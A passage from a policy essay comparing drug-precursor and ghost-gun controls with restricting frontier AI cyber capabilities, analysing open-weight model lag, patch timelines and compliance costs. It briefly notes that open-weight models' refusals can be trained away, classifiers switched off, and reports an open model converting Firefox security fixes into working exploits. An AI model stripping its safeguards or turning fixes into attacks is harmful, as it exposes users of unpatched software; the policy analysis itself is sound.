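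A more important limit is that supply shocks this large are rare. D'Este describes this one as probably the largest in any illegal drug market in the United States. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg warn that it may be a poor guide to ordinary enforcement. A modest shortage might mainly affect casual users, who cause less harm than heavy users.

### Limits on cold medicine in 35 states

The later study by Dobkin and colleagues examined a more typical measure. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much cold medicine a customer could buy and made shops keep it behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most also required identification, and 24 required a logbook. Federal rules extended similar limits to every state during 2006.

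Because states acted at different times, the researchers could use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose police find 100 laboratories a year in each of two states. One state limits cold-medicine sales and its count falls to 50, while the other does nothing and its count falls to 80. Some of the first state's fall of 50 would have happened without the law, because laboratories were becoming less common anyway. Subtracting the second state's fall of 20 leaves an estimated effect of 30 fewer laboratories a year.

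The method works only if the two states would have changed by the same amount without the law. Dobkin and colleagues relaxed this requirement by letting each state follow its own trend, and they checked whether states with and without the laws had followed similar trends before the laws took effect. They used monthly figures for each state, some covering January 2000 to March 2008.

The researchers estimated that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent. The fall was greatest among small laboratories, so domestic output fell less, by about 25 percent. But they found no increase in the drug's quality-adjusted price, no significant change in positive drug tests among workers or hospital patients, and no change in drug arrests. They concluded that users had probably switched to methamphetamine from outside their state.

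The laws were still useful because they reduced the number of small laboratories, which leave toxic waste in homes and can injure the people who live there, including children. Dobkin and colleagues counted this reduction as a success in itself, but they detected no fall in methamphetamine use, which was the laws' larger aim.

The data could have missed some effects. The laboratory counts include only labs that police found, and police may have searched more or less after a new law. Workplace tests leave out people without jobs, who probably include many of the heaviest users. The available test data end in April 2006, less than a year after some states acted.

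Difference-in-differences can also miss a price increase when a market crosses state borders. If a law in Missouri made dealers there buy from suppliers who also served Illinois, the price could rise equally in both states. Subtracting one rise from the other would give zero, even though users in both states were paying more. The study's main result is therefore only that prices did not rise more in states with a law than in states without one.

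D'Este found a short national price rise that such a comparison could miss. In the quarter when 70 percent of the states introduced their limits, the price of a pure gram rose 55 to 108 percent, depending on the quantity sold. A national series has no comparison group, so the timing could be a coincidence, but this is less likely because the prices of heroin, cocaine and marijuana showed no similar jump. Neither study found a lasting price rise.

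### Did the limits reduce crime?

D'Este mainly studied whether the cold-medicine limits affected crime. He compared counties in states that introduced limits in 2005 with counties in states that passed no such law before the federal one, using data from 2001 to 2006. He found that the number of laboratories fell by 37 percent, almost the same as Dobkin and colleagues found. He also estimated that property and violent crime both fell by 8 to 16 percent.

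The 2005 disruption apparently reduced burglary and murder, even though it had no detectable effect on drug use. This is hard to reconcile with the results from 1995, when a much larger disruption halved hospital admissions without substantially reducing crime.

D'Este argues that home production supported small circles of very heavy users, who made the drug for themselves and sold it to family and friends. Closing their laboratories may have cut the most extreme use, which tests of workers and hospital patients could easily miss. In support, he found fewer murders arising from brawls and arguments but no change in murders linked to drug trafficking. He also found a 23 percent fall in arrests for selling the category of drugs that includes methamphetamine, whereas Dobkin and colleagues found no change in such arrests.

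The explanation is possible, but the states D'Este compared already had different drug problems. Those that acted in 2005 did so because methamphetamine was common there, while crack cocaine and heroin were more common in the others. Crime in the two groups moved in parallel before the laws, which supports the comparison, but it might have diverged in 2005 for reasons unrelated to cold medicine. D'Este marked this version of the paper as preliminary, and one draft with an unexpected result isn't enough to credit these laws with preventing a tenth of crime.

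### Larger producers, in Mexico and the Czech Republic

The supply from outside the state often came from Mexico. Dobkin and colleagues report that the DEA saw imports of Mexican methamphetamine increase around the time of the state laws. Large producers were already important before then. D'Este cites a 2006 DEA assessment that most methamphetamine sold in the United States came from "super-labs", each able to make at least 10 pounds in a day. These producers bought precursors in bulk, so they didn't need to buy from pharmacies.

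Limits on shops affected the smaller part of the supply, and the larger part could expand to replace it. Mexican producers might have expanded anyway, since they had lower costs per gram and existing smuggling routes. The state laws at least removed some of their competitors.

Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, looked for a similar change in the Czech Republic. The country has an unusually old and local methamphetamine market, and had 264 of the 300 illicit laboratories that EU countries reported in 2017. Most producers worked in small "kitchen" laboratories and used cold medicine from Czech pharmacies. The government tightened controls on those medicines from 2009, and producers then got them from neighbouring countries.

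Petruželka and Barták used monthly police and hospital records from 2004 to 2016. They used a statistical program to search for points where the average level suddenly changed, rather than comparing the months before and after a chosen date. This suited the Czech rules, which came in gradually over more than a year.

The program found no abrupt change in total methamphetamine arrests or in hospital cases of methamphetamine poisoning right after the 2009 rules. Both rose in 2013, when the police made drug markets a priority, and the researchers attribute most of the rise to this change in policing. Arrests of foreign nationals for methamphetamine offences rose earlier, from an average of 3.3 a month until mid-2009 to 7.8 until early 2013, and then to 14.9.

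The researchers conclude that the rules probably moved supply towards organised and foreign groups, but their evidence is stronger for foreign involvement than for organised crime. Organised-crime arrests averaged 28.1 a month from early 2008 to the start of 2010, 3.8 over the next four years, and 9.2 after that, still below the initial average. Arrests also depend on where police look, and the police records for 2009, the year the rules changed, were missing, so the researchers estimated them from the other years.

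Advance notice helps explain why the rules had so little effect. Czech producers knew the controls were coming and increased their activity beforehand. The two American suppliers, by contrast, lost their registrations before their customers could stock up.

### The fall in fentanyl deaths

U.S. deaths from fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid, rose more than 25-fold in 15 years. They began to fall in mid-2023. The figures in the table come from *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* (Liu, 2026), which was presented to a congressional subcommittee. The second column counts deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone, most of which involve fentanyl.

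| Year | All US overdose deaths | Deaths involving synthetic opioids |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 105,007 | 72,776 |
| 2024 | 79,384 | 47,735 |
| 2025 (provisional estimate) | 69,973 | 38,084 |

In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (January 2026), Vangelov, Humphreys, Caulkins and colleagues suggested that a major disruption in the fentanyl trade had sharply reduced deaths. They thought Chinese government action might have caused the disruption.

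The evidence came from several independent sources. In DEA tests, seized fentanyl powder averaged about 25 percent purity in 2023 and 11 percent by the end of 2024. Fentanyl seizures also fell. Overdose deaths dropped in Canada at about the same time as in the United States, although the two countries have very different drug policies, which suggests a shared cause.

Drug users also wrote about shortages. In *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, Vangelov and Reuter counted how many discussions in a Reddit forum about fentanyl used the word "drought". It appeared in 18 of 13,682 discussions (0.13 percent) from January 2020 to June 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 (3.6 percent) from July 2023 to October 2024, a share about 27 times as high. The size and timing of this increase make it hard to dismiss, although people who post on Reddit aren't typical fentanyl users, and one popular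 complaint can lead others to adopt the same word.

### Why China is a plausible cause

In May 2019, China banned the whole chemical family of fentanyl-related drugs. Liu explains that Chinese suppliers then became less important as sellers of finished fentanyl and more important as sellers of its ingredients, which criminal groups in Mexico turned into the drug. As with American cold tablets, controlling one form of the product made another more valuable.

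If Mexican producers depend on Chinese ingredients, Chinese enforcement could cause a shortage. The DEA wrote in its 2025 threat assessment that many producers in Mexico seemed to have trouble getting some key precursors, and that this was consistent with the fall in fentanyl purity in 2024.

The dates are a problem, though. Deaths started to fall in mid-2023, but the Chinese measures that outsiders can date came later:

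| Date | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Public warning to chemical companies after the US and Chinese presidents met |
| January 2024 | First meeting of a joint US–Chinese working group on drugs |
| September 2024 | Controls on seven more chemicals |
| July 2025 | Controls on two more |
| November 2025 | Export licences for 13 chemicals going to the United States, Canada or Mexico |
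| May 2026 | Three chemicals added to that export list |

A warning in November 2023 cannot explain a decline that began that summer. China might have acted against some companies earlier without announcing it, but Midgette and Reuter (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* that critics doubt it did. Reuter was also one of Vangelov's co-authors, and this later essay treats China's role as less certain than the supply shock. Chinese measures could still have deepened a shortage that something else had started.

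Liu points out that adding a chemical to a list is easier than enforcing the ban. To judge enforcement, outsiders would need to see refused export licences, customs seizures and prosecutions, and China has published little about these. She concludes that Chinese controls may have contributed, but that nobody has established that they reduced American deaths. The University of Maryland was less careful, announcing the study under the headline *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths*.

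### Tests of the supply-shock explanation

Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, tested the claim by US region. They reasoned that if purity drives deaths, deaths should have risen when purity rose. The DEA's figure for purity doubled from July 2022 to September 2023. Over the same months, the fentanyl death rate fell by 45 percent in the Midwest, 20 percent in the Northeast and 15 percent in the South, but rose by 9 percent in the West.

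Purity then fell by 55 percent in the year to September 2024, and deaths fell by 44 to 49 percent in every region. Comparing September 2024 with July 2022 weakens the support these declines give to the supply-shock explanation. Purity was nearly the same at both dates, at 12.8 percent in July 2022 and 11.2 percent in September 2024, but the Midwest's monthly death rate dropped from 2.93 to 0.83 per 100,000 people.

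Two series that rise and fall over the same years can look related by accident, so the researchers also tested negative controls, which are series that couldn't plausibly cause overdoses. Deaths were more strongly correlated with consumer price inflation (0.63) than they were with fentanyl purity in the original study (0.37). After the researchers removed the shared trend, the correlation with inflation changed direction, which suggests it was spurious. They argue that much of the correlation with purity could be spurious too.

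Their criticism of the purity data is especially damaging. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA directed more of its testing to wholesale seizures of at least 800 grams, which tend to be purer than drugs on the street, so the apparent peak in purity may come partly from that change. But this also weakens their own regional test, because if purity did not really double before September 2023, there is no reason to expect deaths to have risen with it. Each half of the test also covers only 12 to 15 months, which is very short for this kind of analysis.

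Dahlen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*, used a different measure, the share of all drug seizures that contained fentanyl. This share fell from 28.8 percent to 23.2 percent while opioid deaths halved. Based on the relation between the share and deaths across states, they estimated that the drop in the share was associated with about 340 fewer deaths a month, or 9 percent of the decline. This probably underestimates the whole supply effect. If every dealer sold fentanyl at half its former strength, the drug would be less deadly but the share would stay the same.

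Urine tests avoid some of these problems, because they don't depend on what police seize. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* reports falling fentanyl levels among people entering treatment. A weaker supply could explain such results, but so could people deliberately using less.

### Other reasons deaths may have fallen

*Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) counts eight states where the death rate peaked in 2020, 17 in 2021 and another 20 before mid-2023. These peaks came before the supposed shock in 2023, so it can't have started the decline in those states, though it could have sped it up. In every region, deaths slowed most sharply in 2024.

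The pandemic is one alternative explanation for the fall in overdose deaths. These deaths rose in waves that roughly followed the main coronavirus variants, so some of the later fall may be a return to normal. Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, whose argument the Cato Institute summarises, also suggest that many of the people at greatest risk may have died during the pandemic years, leaving fewer who could die later. Canada had the same pandemic, so the parallel decline there doesn't show that a supply shock was the cause.

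Better treatment is a less convincing explanation for such a sudden change. Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, went on sale without a prescription in 2023, but Midgette and Reuter cite an early study in which only about 9 percent of pharmacies stocked it. Ambulance calls involving naloxone fell by 25 to 30 percent between 2022 and 2025, which suggests that there were fewer overdoses. More rescues by bystanders wouldn't necessarily have caused that drop. A rule change also let more doctors prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, but the number of patients receiving it hardly rose.

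Users may have become more cautious as dealers increasingly mixed fentanyl with xylazine, an animal tranquilliser that can cause severe wounds. The share of fentanyl powder samples containing xylazine rose from about 20 percent to almost 40 percent within two years. In one study, 46 of 52 people interviewed said they had used less, stopped or changed how they took the drug. Xylazine also spread from east to west, as the fall in deaths did. This explanation depends mostly on interviews, so it's hard to say how much of the fall in deaths it could explain.

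*Why have overdose deaths decreased?*, published in 2025, points to a shrinking number of users, because falling opioid prescriptions introduced fewer people to these drugs. It also cites a 2022 model that correctly predicted that deaths would peak in 2023. That prediction is some evidence for the explanation, but fewer new users would normally reduce deaths gradually, and deaths fell by a quarter in one year.

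Midgette and Reuter note that overdose deaths without fentanyl have stayed at about 21,000 to 22,000 a year since 2018. A general recovery from the pandemic should have reduced those deaths too, which is another reason to look for a cause within the fentanyl market. Overall, a weaker supply probably contributed to the fall in overdose deaths in 2024, but it is less likely to have started the fall, and it is uncertain whether China was responsible.

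### The newest data

U.S. drug overdose deaths are still falling, but more slowly. They dropped by 12 percent in the year to March 2026, while reported deaths rose in 430 counties (Jennings, 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*).

Supply may already be recovering in the West. In *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine*, Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026) report that fentanyl concentrations in the urine of patients in addiction treatment there fell by 59 percent from early 2023 to the third quarter of 2024. Concentrations then rose by 268 percent in two years, to about 50 percent above their starting level. Over the same period, signs of fentanyl powder, which is generally stronger than counterfeit pills, became more common at the scenes of deaths in the West, while signs of pills became less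 common.

Elsewhere, concentrations in the third quarter of 2026 were still below their early-2023 level, by 38 percent in the Northeast, 34 percent in the Midwest and 65 percent in the South. If these figures reflect one national shortage, it has lasted much longer in some regions than the 1995 shortage did. The figures are equally consistent with several regional markets that each changed for their own reasons.

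### When controls reduced supply

| Control | Who lost access or faced new limits | What happened to use or harm |
|---|---|---|
| US action of 1995 | Customers of two suppliers with over half the market | Hospital admissions halved, then recovered within about 18 months |
| US state limits, 2004–2006 | Customers of ordinary shops | No detectable change |
| Czech limits from 2009 | Customers of pharmacies | No fall in arrests or poisonings |
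| Possible Chinese action from 2023 | Mexican buyers of Chinese chemicals | Deaths fell sharply, for disputed reasons |

The 1995 action worked because the DEA could remove half the supply by closing two businesses. Only large factories can make ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, so buyers had few other suppliers. The retail limits applied at the other end of the chain, where methamphetamine makers could buy from thousands of shops and larger producers were ready to fill the gap. Earlier research by Cunningham and Liu, which Petruželka and Barták mention, similarly found that US rules on the chemicals large producers used reduced methamphetamine arrests for a while, but rules on small producers' chemicals did not.

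Surprise probably mattered as well. Czech producers prepared for the new rules, and successive US laws gave makers years to learn which products remained exempt. However, a government can rarely surprise makers more than once. After 1995, they had good reason not to depend on two suppliers.

The third condition is that substitutes arrive slowly. Methamphetamine makers needed up to eighteen months to recover in 1995, but when the state limits took effect, Mexican supply was already available. The Cato Institute expects fentanyl producers to adapt by buying ingredients from India or Myanmar, or by making nitazenes, another family of strong opioids that doesn't need the same ingredients. That forecast is reasonable given the history, but Maryland Today reports that the decline has lasted longer than experts expected.

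These conditions come from only a few cases, and the only clear success met all three, so we cannot tell which matters most.

### The value of a temporary shortage

A drug control can still be worthwhile if the market later recovers, though critics of drug enforcement often treat recovery as proof that the control failed. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* argues that disruptions usually lead to new harms that cancel or exceed the benefit. A simple calculation helps to show whether a temporary gain was worthwhile.

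Suppose a region has 100 amphetamine-related hospital admissions a month. A crackdown immediately halves them, and they then return to 100 in a straight line over eighteen months. The average reduction is 25 a month, so the region avoids 25 × 18 = 450 admissions, a quarter of the 1,800 it would otherwise have had. The market's recovery does not cause those 450 admissions to happen later.

The number of admissions avoided depends on how the market recovers. If half of the remaining gap closed every three months, admissions would be almost back to normal after eighteen months, and the region would have avoided only about 210. But methamphetamine use was rising before the 1995 action, so admissions might have climbed above 100 without it. In that case, the true benefit would be larger.

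Filter's objection is that a crackdown could drive out small producers and leave the market to larger ones, who sell more of the drug. If admissions then settled at 105 a month instead of 100, the extra five a month would cancel the 450 after 90 months, or seven and a half years. A small permanent harm can therefore outweigh a large temporary benefit, but it takes a long time. None of the studies followed a market for long enough, with a good enough comparison, to show whether this happened.

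The stakes are much larger for fentanyl. If US overdose deaths had stayed at their 2023 level, about 60,000 more people would have died in 2024 and 2025. A supply shock that caused a tenth of the decline would have saved about 6,000 lives, even if producers had fully recovered by the end of 2025.

The same arithmetic applies to a head start in computer security, such as the one Project Glasswing gave selected defenders. A short delay could have a more lasting benefit in software than it had in methamphetamine, because a flaw that a hospital repairs during the head start stays repaired, whereas a drug market returns to roughly where it was after a shortage. That benefit depends on defenders finding the flaws and installing the repairs before attackers get a similar model.

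## Homemade guns and open-weight models as substitutes

An attacker doesn't need to deceive or steal from a provider if another developer publishes an equally capable model. Gun regulators have faced a similar problem for years, because someone who would fail a dealer's background check may be able to make a gun at home.

Homemade guns, often called ghost guns, usually have no serial number, so police can't trace them. Police recovered more than 92,000 of them between 2017 and 2023, and The Trace (2025) reports that the vast majority came from kits. Kit makers left the frame or receiver, the part that US law treats as the gun, partly unfinished and claimed that they weren't selling guns. Giffords (2026), a gun-control group, notes that these companies ran no background checks and that some sold to children and people with disqualifying criminal records.

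### Bringing kits under dealer controls

Kits still came from companies, so the government could regulate them. An ATF rule that took effect on 24 August 2022 requires makers of kits and partly finished frames to get a licence, put serial numbers on their products and run background checks on buyers, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026).

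ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* counts the homemade guns that police recovered and submitted for tracing. The total rose from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,232 in 2022, then hardly changed in 2023, the rule's first full year. But the total includes conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire like a machine gun. The kit rule changed little for these devices, because federal law already classed them as machine guns. The last column of the table excludes them.

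| Year | Total | Conversion devices | Total without conversion devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

Excluding conversion devices, recoveries of homemade guns fell by 11 percent in 2023 after years of rapid growth. ATF attributes some of the earlier growth to police getting better at recognising and reporting these guns. If police were still improving in 2023, the true fall was larger than 11 percent.

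Recoveries also lag behind changes in sales, because kits sold before the rule are still in circulation. A Baltimore police official told Good Morning America that it would take years to get rid of the ghost guns already on the street.

Figures from cities suggest that the decline continued. Everytown found that recoveries of guns made by Polymer80, once the largest kit maker, fell by 43 percent between 2022 and 2024. *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026) reports that New York police seized 304 ghost guns by 10 August 2024, 168 by the same date in 2025 and 199 by the same date in 2026. The latest increase is small, so it may not mean much.

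The rule has survived review so far, with one exception. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2, but decided only that ATF had the authority to issue it. The Trump administration reviewed the rule and left it in place, AmmoLand (2026) reported in April. On 17 August 2026 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the rule violated the constitutional right to bear arms and was too vague.

The judge's order covers only some of Defense Distributed's products, and it protects the company and the members of a gun-rights group. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) notes that this includes future members, so the exemption could grow. The Justice Department was still considering an appeal six days after the ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates’ trust* (2026). The increase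 in New York came before the ruling, so the ruling can't have caused it.

### How much of the fall came from the rule

Falling crime explains little of the 2023 drop in ghost gun recoveries. ATF received about 1 percent fewer trace requests for crime guns of all kinds that year. If ghost gun recoveries had fallen at the same rate, police would have recovered about 300 fewer, not 2,634 fewer. Falling crime may explain more of the later decline. Total traces fell slightly in 2025 for the second year in a row, while crime was falling rapidly (Asher, 2026, *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story*).

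State laws and lawsuits are stronger alternatives to the federal rule as explanations for the decline. At least 17 states had passed their own laws on homemade guns by the time of ATF's report. Recoveries in California, the state with the most, first fell in 2022, when the federal rule was in force for only the last four months. By 2023 they were more than 23 percent below their 2021 peak, according to The Trace (2024). Sellers may have started to pull back when ATF published the rule in April 2022, but California also introduced strict laws around that time.

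Philadelphia sued Polymer80 and another supplier, and the case settled for $1.3 million. Three other companies agreed to stop selling gun parts without serial numbers in California and to pay a combined $675,000 in penalties. According to *Ghost Guns Still A Threat Despite Falling Numbers At Crime Scenes*, an article from Crime and Justice News, Polymer80 had shut down by the end of 2024. The closure removed a major supplier in every state, including those without their own ghost-gun laws.

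The rule probably caused part of the fall, because it restricted the source of most ghost guns just before their rapid growth ended. These figures don't show how large that part was. Comparing states with and without their own laws would help, but ATF's state figures combine 2022 with 2023, so they don't show how each state changed after the rule.

Fewer ghost guns also doesn't necessarily mean fewer armed criminals, because some people who would have bought a kit may have turned to stolen pistols or straw purchases instead. Everytown reports that Glock pistols' share of recovered crime guns rose from 18 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, although demand for Glocks convertible to automatic fire could also explain the rise.

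### Printed guns and shared files

Others may have switched to 3D-printed guns. In 20 cities that kept records, police recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024 (Michigan Public, 2025). That is still few next to the 21,674 homemade guns that police recovered nationally in 2023. So far, printing seems to have replaced only some of the kits. Printing a gun takes equipment and patience that buying a kit did not.

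People can print a gun instead of buying one, so officials have tried to control the design files and the printers. New Jersey restricts sharing the files. Defense Distributed argued that this violated free speech, but a federal appeals court ruled against the company in February 2026 because it hadn't given enough detail about its code (Bloomberg Law, *NJ Ghost Gun Design Ban Upheld in Coding-as-Speech Case*, 2026). The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Manhattan's district attorney has asked a Chinese printer maker to install software that would stop its printers from making gun parts.

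An open-weight AI model is also a set of files, and similar questions arise about who could control it.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general ability. In May 2026, it used this index to estimate that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

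The lag is longer in computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. Because the lag varies this much between tasks, none of these figures is a reliable estimate of the lag in biology. A developer could also leave data about dangerous pathogens out of a model's training, which would lengthen the lag in biology without affecting the general index much.

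These estimates may understate how long defenders have, because they measure how long ago a closed model reached the level that open models have reached today. Defenders need to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, which could be longer if that model was a big jump. In June 2026, for instance, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used and Claude Fable 5 scored 60, but the 3.4-month figure does not measure how long an open model would take to score 60.

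Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so if open-weight models lag by six to seven months, a comparable one would be released in October or November. Unless Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead, the head start that Project Glasswing gave its first partners may already be over.

### Nobody to screen the user

Once the developer of an open-weight model publishes the files, other people can copy them and pass them on. The developer can't check who runs the model, read the requests or close an account. If it later finds that the model is dangerous, it can take down its own copy but not anyone else's.

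The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can train it further until it stops refusing. Researchers have repeatedly done this with open-weight models, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. A separate classifier is even easier to avoid, since whoever runs the model can leave it off. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo. This probably suits biology better than computer security, because finding flaws in software takes much the same skills as writing software.

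Any safeguards GLM-5.3 had didn't stop Epoch AI from using it to develop attacks on Firefox. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's source code before users get the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

Companies that host open-weight models could still do some screening, because the largest models are too big for a home computer. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Tunguz, 2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1,400 gigabytes, the memory of about 44 high-end gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Most people who want to use it will therefore pay someone else to run it.

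A company that runs the model for its customers sees their requests, so it could check identities, use a classifier and close accounts, as Anthropic does. A company that only rents out computers normally doesn't see what a customer's model is doing, but it knows who is paying and how much computing power they use. Customers can choose among hosts in many countries, so attackers could avoid either kind of check by finding a careless host, just as groups buying cold tablets around Los Angeles found the one pharmacy chain with a weak logbook.

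Screening by hosts would also work only for a limited time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. If that holds for computer security, an ability that large open-weight models gain six or seven months after the best models would be available on a home computer at most five or six months later.

### What a delay is worth

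If a provider restricts a new ability to vetted defenders and an open-weight model gains the same ability L months later, defenders get at most L months of exclusive use. They may get less if attackers steal or buy access to the closed model, or if another provider sells a similar model with weaker safeguards.

How much defenders can do in that time depends on how quickly they repair flaws. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Customers then have to install the fix. Suppose half of the computers that are still vulnerable get the fix every two months. If a defender finds the flaw on the first day and the fix takes F months, the share of computers repaired before the L-month head start ends is 1 − 0.5^((L − F)/2).

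| Head start (L) | Repaired if the fix takes one month | Repaired if the fix takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 65% | 29% |
| 6.5 months | 85% | 70% |
| 12 months | 98% | 96% |

Whether the fix takes one month or three hardly matters with a 12-month head start, but it matters a great deal with a four-month one. If the software maker uses the full 90 days in the four-month case, most computers are still vulnerable when the head start ends. The date of discovery matters just as much. If the head start is 6.5 months and a defender finds the flaw after three, a 90-day fix reaches 16 percent of computers in time, rather than 70 percent.

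The Firefox result suggests that even these figures may be too optimistic for open-source software. An open-weight model that can't find a flaw by itself may still be able to work out an attack from the published fix. The head start for that flaw then ends when the fix appears, however far the model trails in general. A browser that updates itself may be exposed for only a few days, but a hospital server that can go offline only during planned maintenance could be exposed for months, and it might have been safer if nobody had found the flaw.

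Biological defences take far longer. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, got approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most of the world waited much longer for a dose. A four-month head start would end before a vaccine finished its trials, and a 12-month one soon after the first doses. The Covid-19 researchers also knew which virus they were fighting, and nobody can vaccinate a population in advance against every pathogen someone might design.

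An open-weight model can't supply the physical materials for a biological attack, though. Companies that make synthetic DNA can still check their customers and orders, as suppliers of precursor chemicals do. For biology, those checks may matter more than restricting access to a model for a few months.

### Are restrictions futile once a substitute exists?

Some people conclude from this that restrictions are pointless, because criminals will download an open-weight model while honest security firms fill in application forms.

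The kit rule is some evidence that a control can work even when a substitute is available. People could already print guns when the rule took effect, but recoveries of homemade guns fell, and printed guns have replaced only some of the kits. A substitute that takes more effort will put off some users, even if it is legal and free.

But this is weaker evidence for AI than it looks, because renting a computer to run an open-weight model is much less trouble than printing a reliable gun, and $1,000 for a working attack is a small expense for an extortionist who expects a large ransom. The people who give up are likely to be the less skilled and less determined. Keeping them out is still useful because there may be many of them, but a restriction can't do much about a professional group once it has a good enough open-weight model.

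The argument that controls are futile is strongest for tasks that open-weight models already do well, because blocking such a task in one model protects almost nobody. The exploit that led to the June shutdown of Fable 5 is a similar case, since every other model Anthropic tested could write it too.

The other conclusion is that a temporary restriction is justified if defenders use the time well. Project Glasswing's first partners found many flaws, but Anthropic acknowledges that the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing them. To repair the first 10,000 flaws in 6.5 months, software makers would have to fix more than 1,500 a month, and customers would still have to install the fixes. The number of computers repaired would be much better evidence that defenders had used the time well than the number of flaws found.

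Some uses of the head start avoid this bottleneck. Many Glasswing partners also use the model to check new software before they release it, and customers never have to install a fix for a flaw caught at that stage. This is the most plausible route to what Anthropic calls a "permanent advantage for defenders", although each new model may find flaws that the last one missed.

A temporary restriction therefore makes sense in computer security if the restricted model is well ahead of the open ones and repairs take weeks rather than months. The same reasoning also implies that the restriction should end. Anthropic and OpenAI could test the best open-weight model on each restricted task every few months, and stop requiring approval for tasks that it does as well and as cheaply as the restricted model.

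## The burden on legitimate buyers

Any control burdens honest customers, whether or not it stops dishonest ones. The hospital's security engineer loses time waiting for approval, and her employer spends money preparing the evidence. She gives up some privacy if the provider stores her code. Even after approval, a classifier may wrongly refuse her request, or the provider may send it to a weaker model. People who buy cold tablets, guns and painkillers face versions of the same five burdens, but researchers have estimated the monetary cost of very few of them.

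### The price of a trip to the counter

Finlay, Stoecker and Cunningham (2015), in *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*, tried to value the inconvenience of buying restricted cold medicine. In November 2014 they recruited 2,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them $1 each.

Each person saw ten sets of four options. In each set, two options were pseudoephedrine products with different prices and restrictions. The third was an unrestricted product containing phenylephrine, a decongestant that is no use for making methamphetamine, and the fourth was to buy nothing. If someone picks a $16 box from the open shelf over an otherwise identical $10 box from behind the counter, avoiding the counter must be worth at least $6 to them. The researchers used thousands of such choices to estimate how much cheaper a box would have to be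 for the average person to accept each restriction. A negative figure means people would pay extra for the feature.

| Feature | All 1,561 people in the analysis | The 648 who had bought pseudoephedrine in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Sold behind the counter | $9.68 | $12.43 |
| Prescription required | $14.17 | $15.38 |
| Phenylephrine instead of pseudoephedrine | $4.09 | $7.35 |
| Identification required | −$0.65 (not significant) | −$2.54 |
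| Limit on purchases | −$3.85 | −$5.08 |

The prescription figure excludes what people said they paid to see a doctor, because the researchers had already added that to the price. Showing identification had no significant cost. That is plausible for someone already at the counter with a driving licence, but the sample probably included few people without identification.

To get a national total, Finlay and colleagues started from the 203,734 kilograms of pseudoephedrine sold in 2010. A large box contains 96 tablets of 30 milligrams each, or 2.88 grams, so this comes to about 70.7 million boxes. They subtracted the 19.5 percent of sales that the DEA thought went to illegal use, which left 57 million. Selling from behind the counter costs honest customers $9.68 a box, or about $550 million a year. A national prescription rule would cost $14.17 a box, or about $810 million a year.

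Federal law moved the tablets behind the counter in 2006, so Americans were already paying the first of these costs. A national prescription rule would have added about $260 million. The totals also depend on box size. If the average box held 48 tablets, there would be twice as many boxes and the $550 million would become $1.1 billion.

The choices in the experiment were hypothetical, and the researchers accept that people may have reacted to the word "prescription" more strongly than they would in a shop, which would exaggerate the cost. They weighted the answers to match the US population, but only 11 percent of respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 43 percent of adults, so the results depend heavily on that small group. The analysis also leaves out every choice in which someone preferred to buy nothing, and the people who made those choices may have minded the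 restrictions most.

A more serious problem is that some of the results are the opposite of what one would expect. The researchers interpret their results to mean that people would pay $3.85 more for a box with a purchase limit, a finding they call counter-intuitive. Their published equation makes this harder to explain. A positive coefficient in it makes people more likely to choose a product, and the coefficients for counter sales and prescriptions are both positive. Taken literally, this means people disliked purchase limits but liked having to see a doctor. The researchers may have coded the restrictions in reverse without mentioning it. But at least one result is strange whether or not they did, so $550 million is a shaky figure to weigh against the fall in small methamphetamine laboratories.

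### Compliance costs for chemical firms

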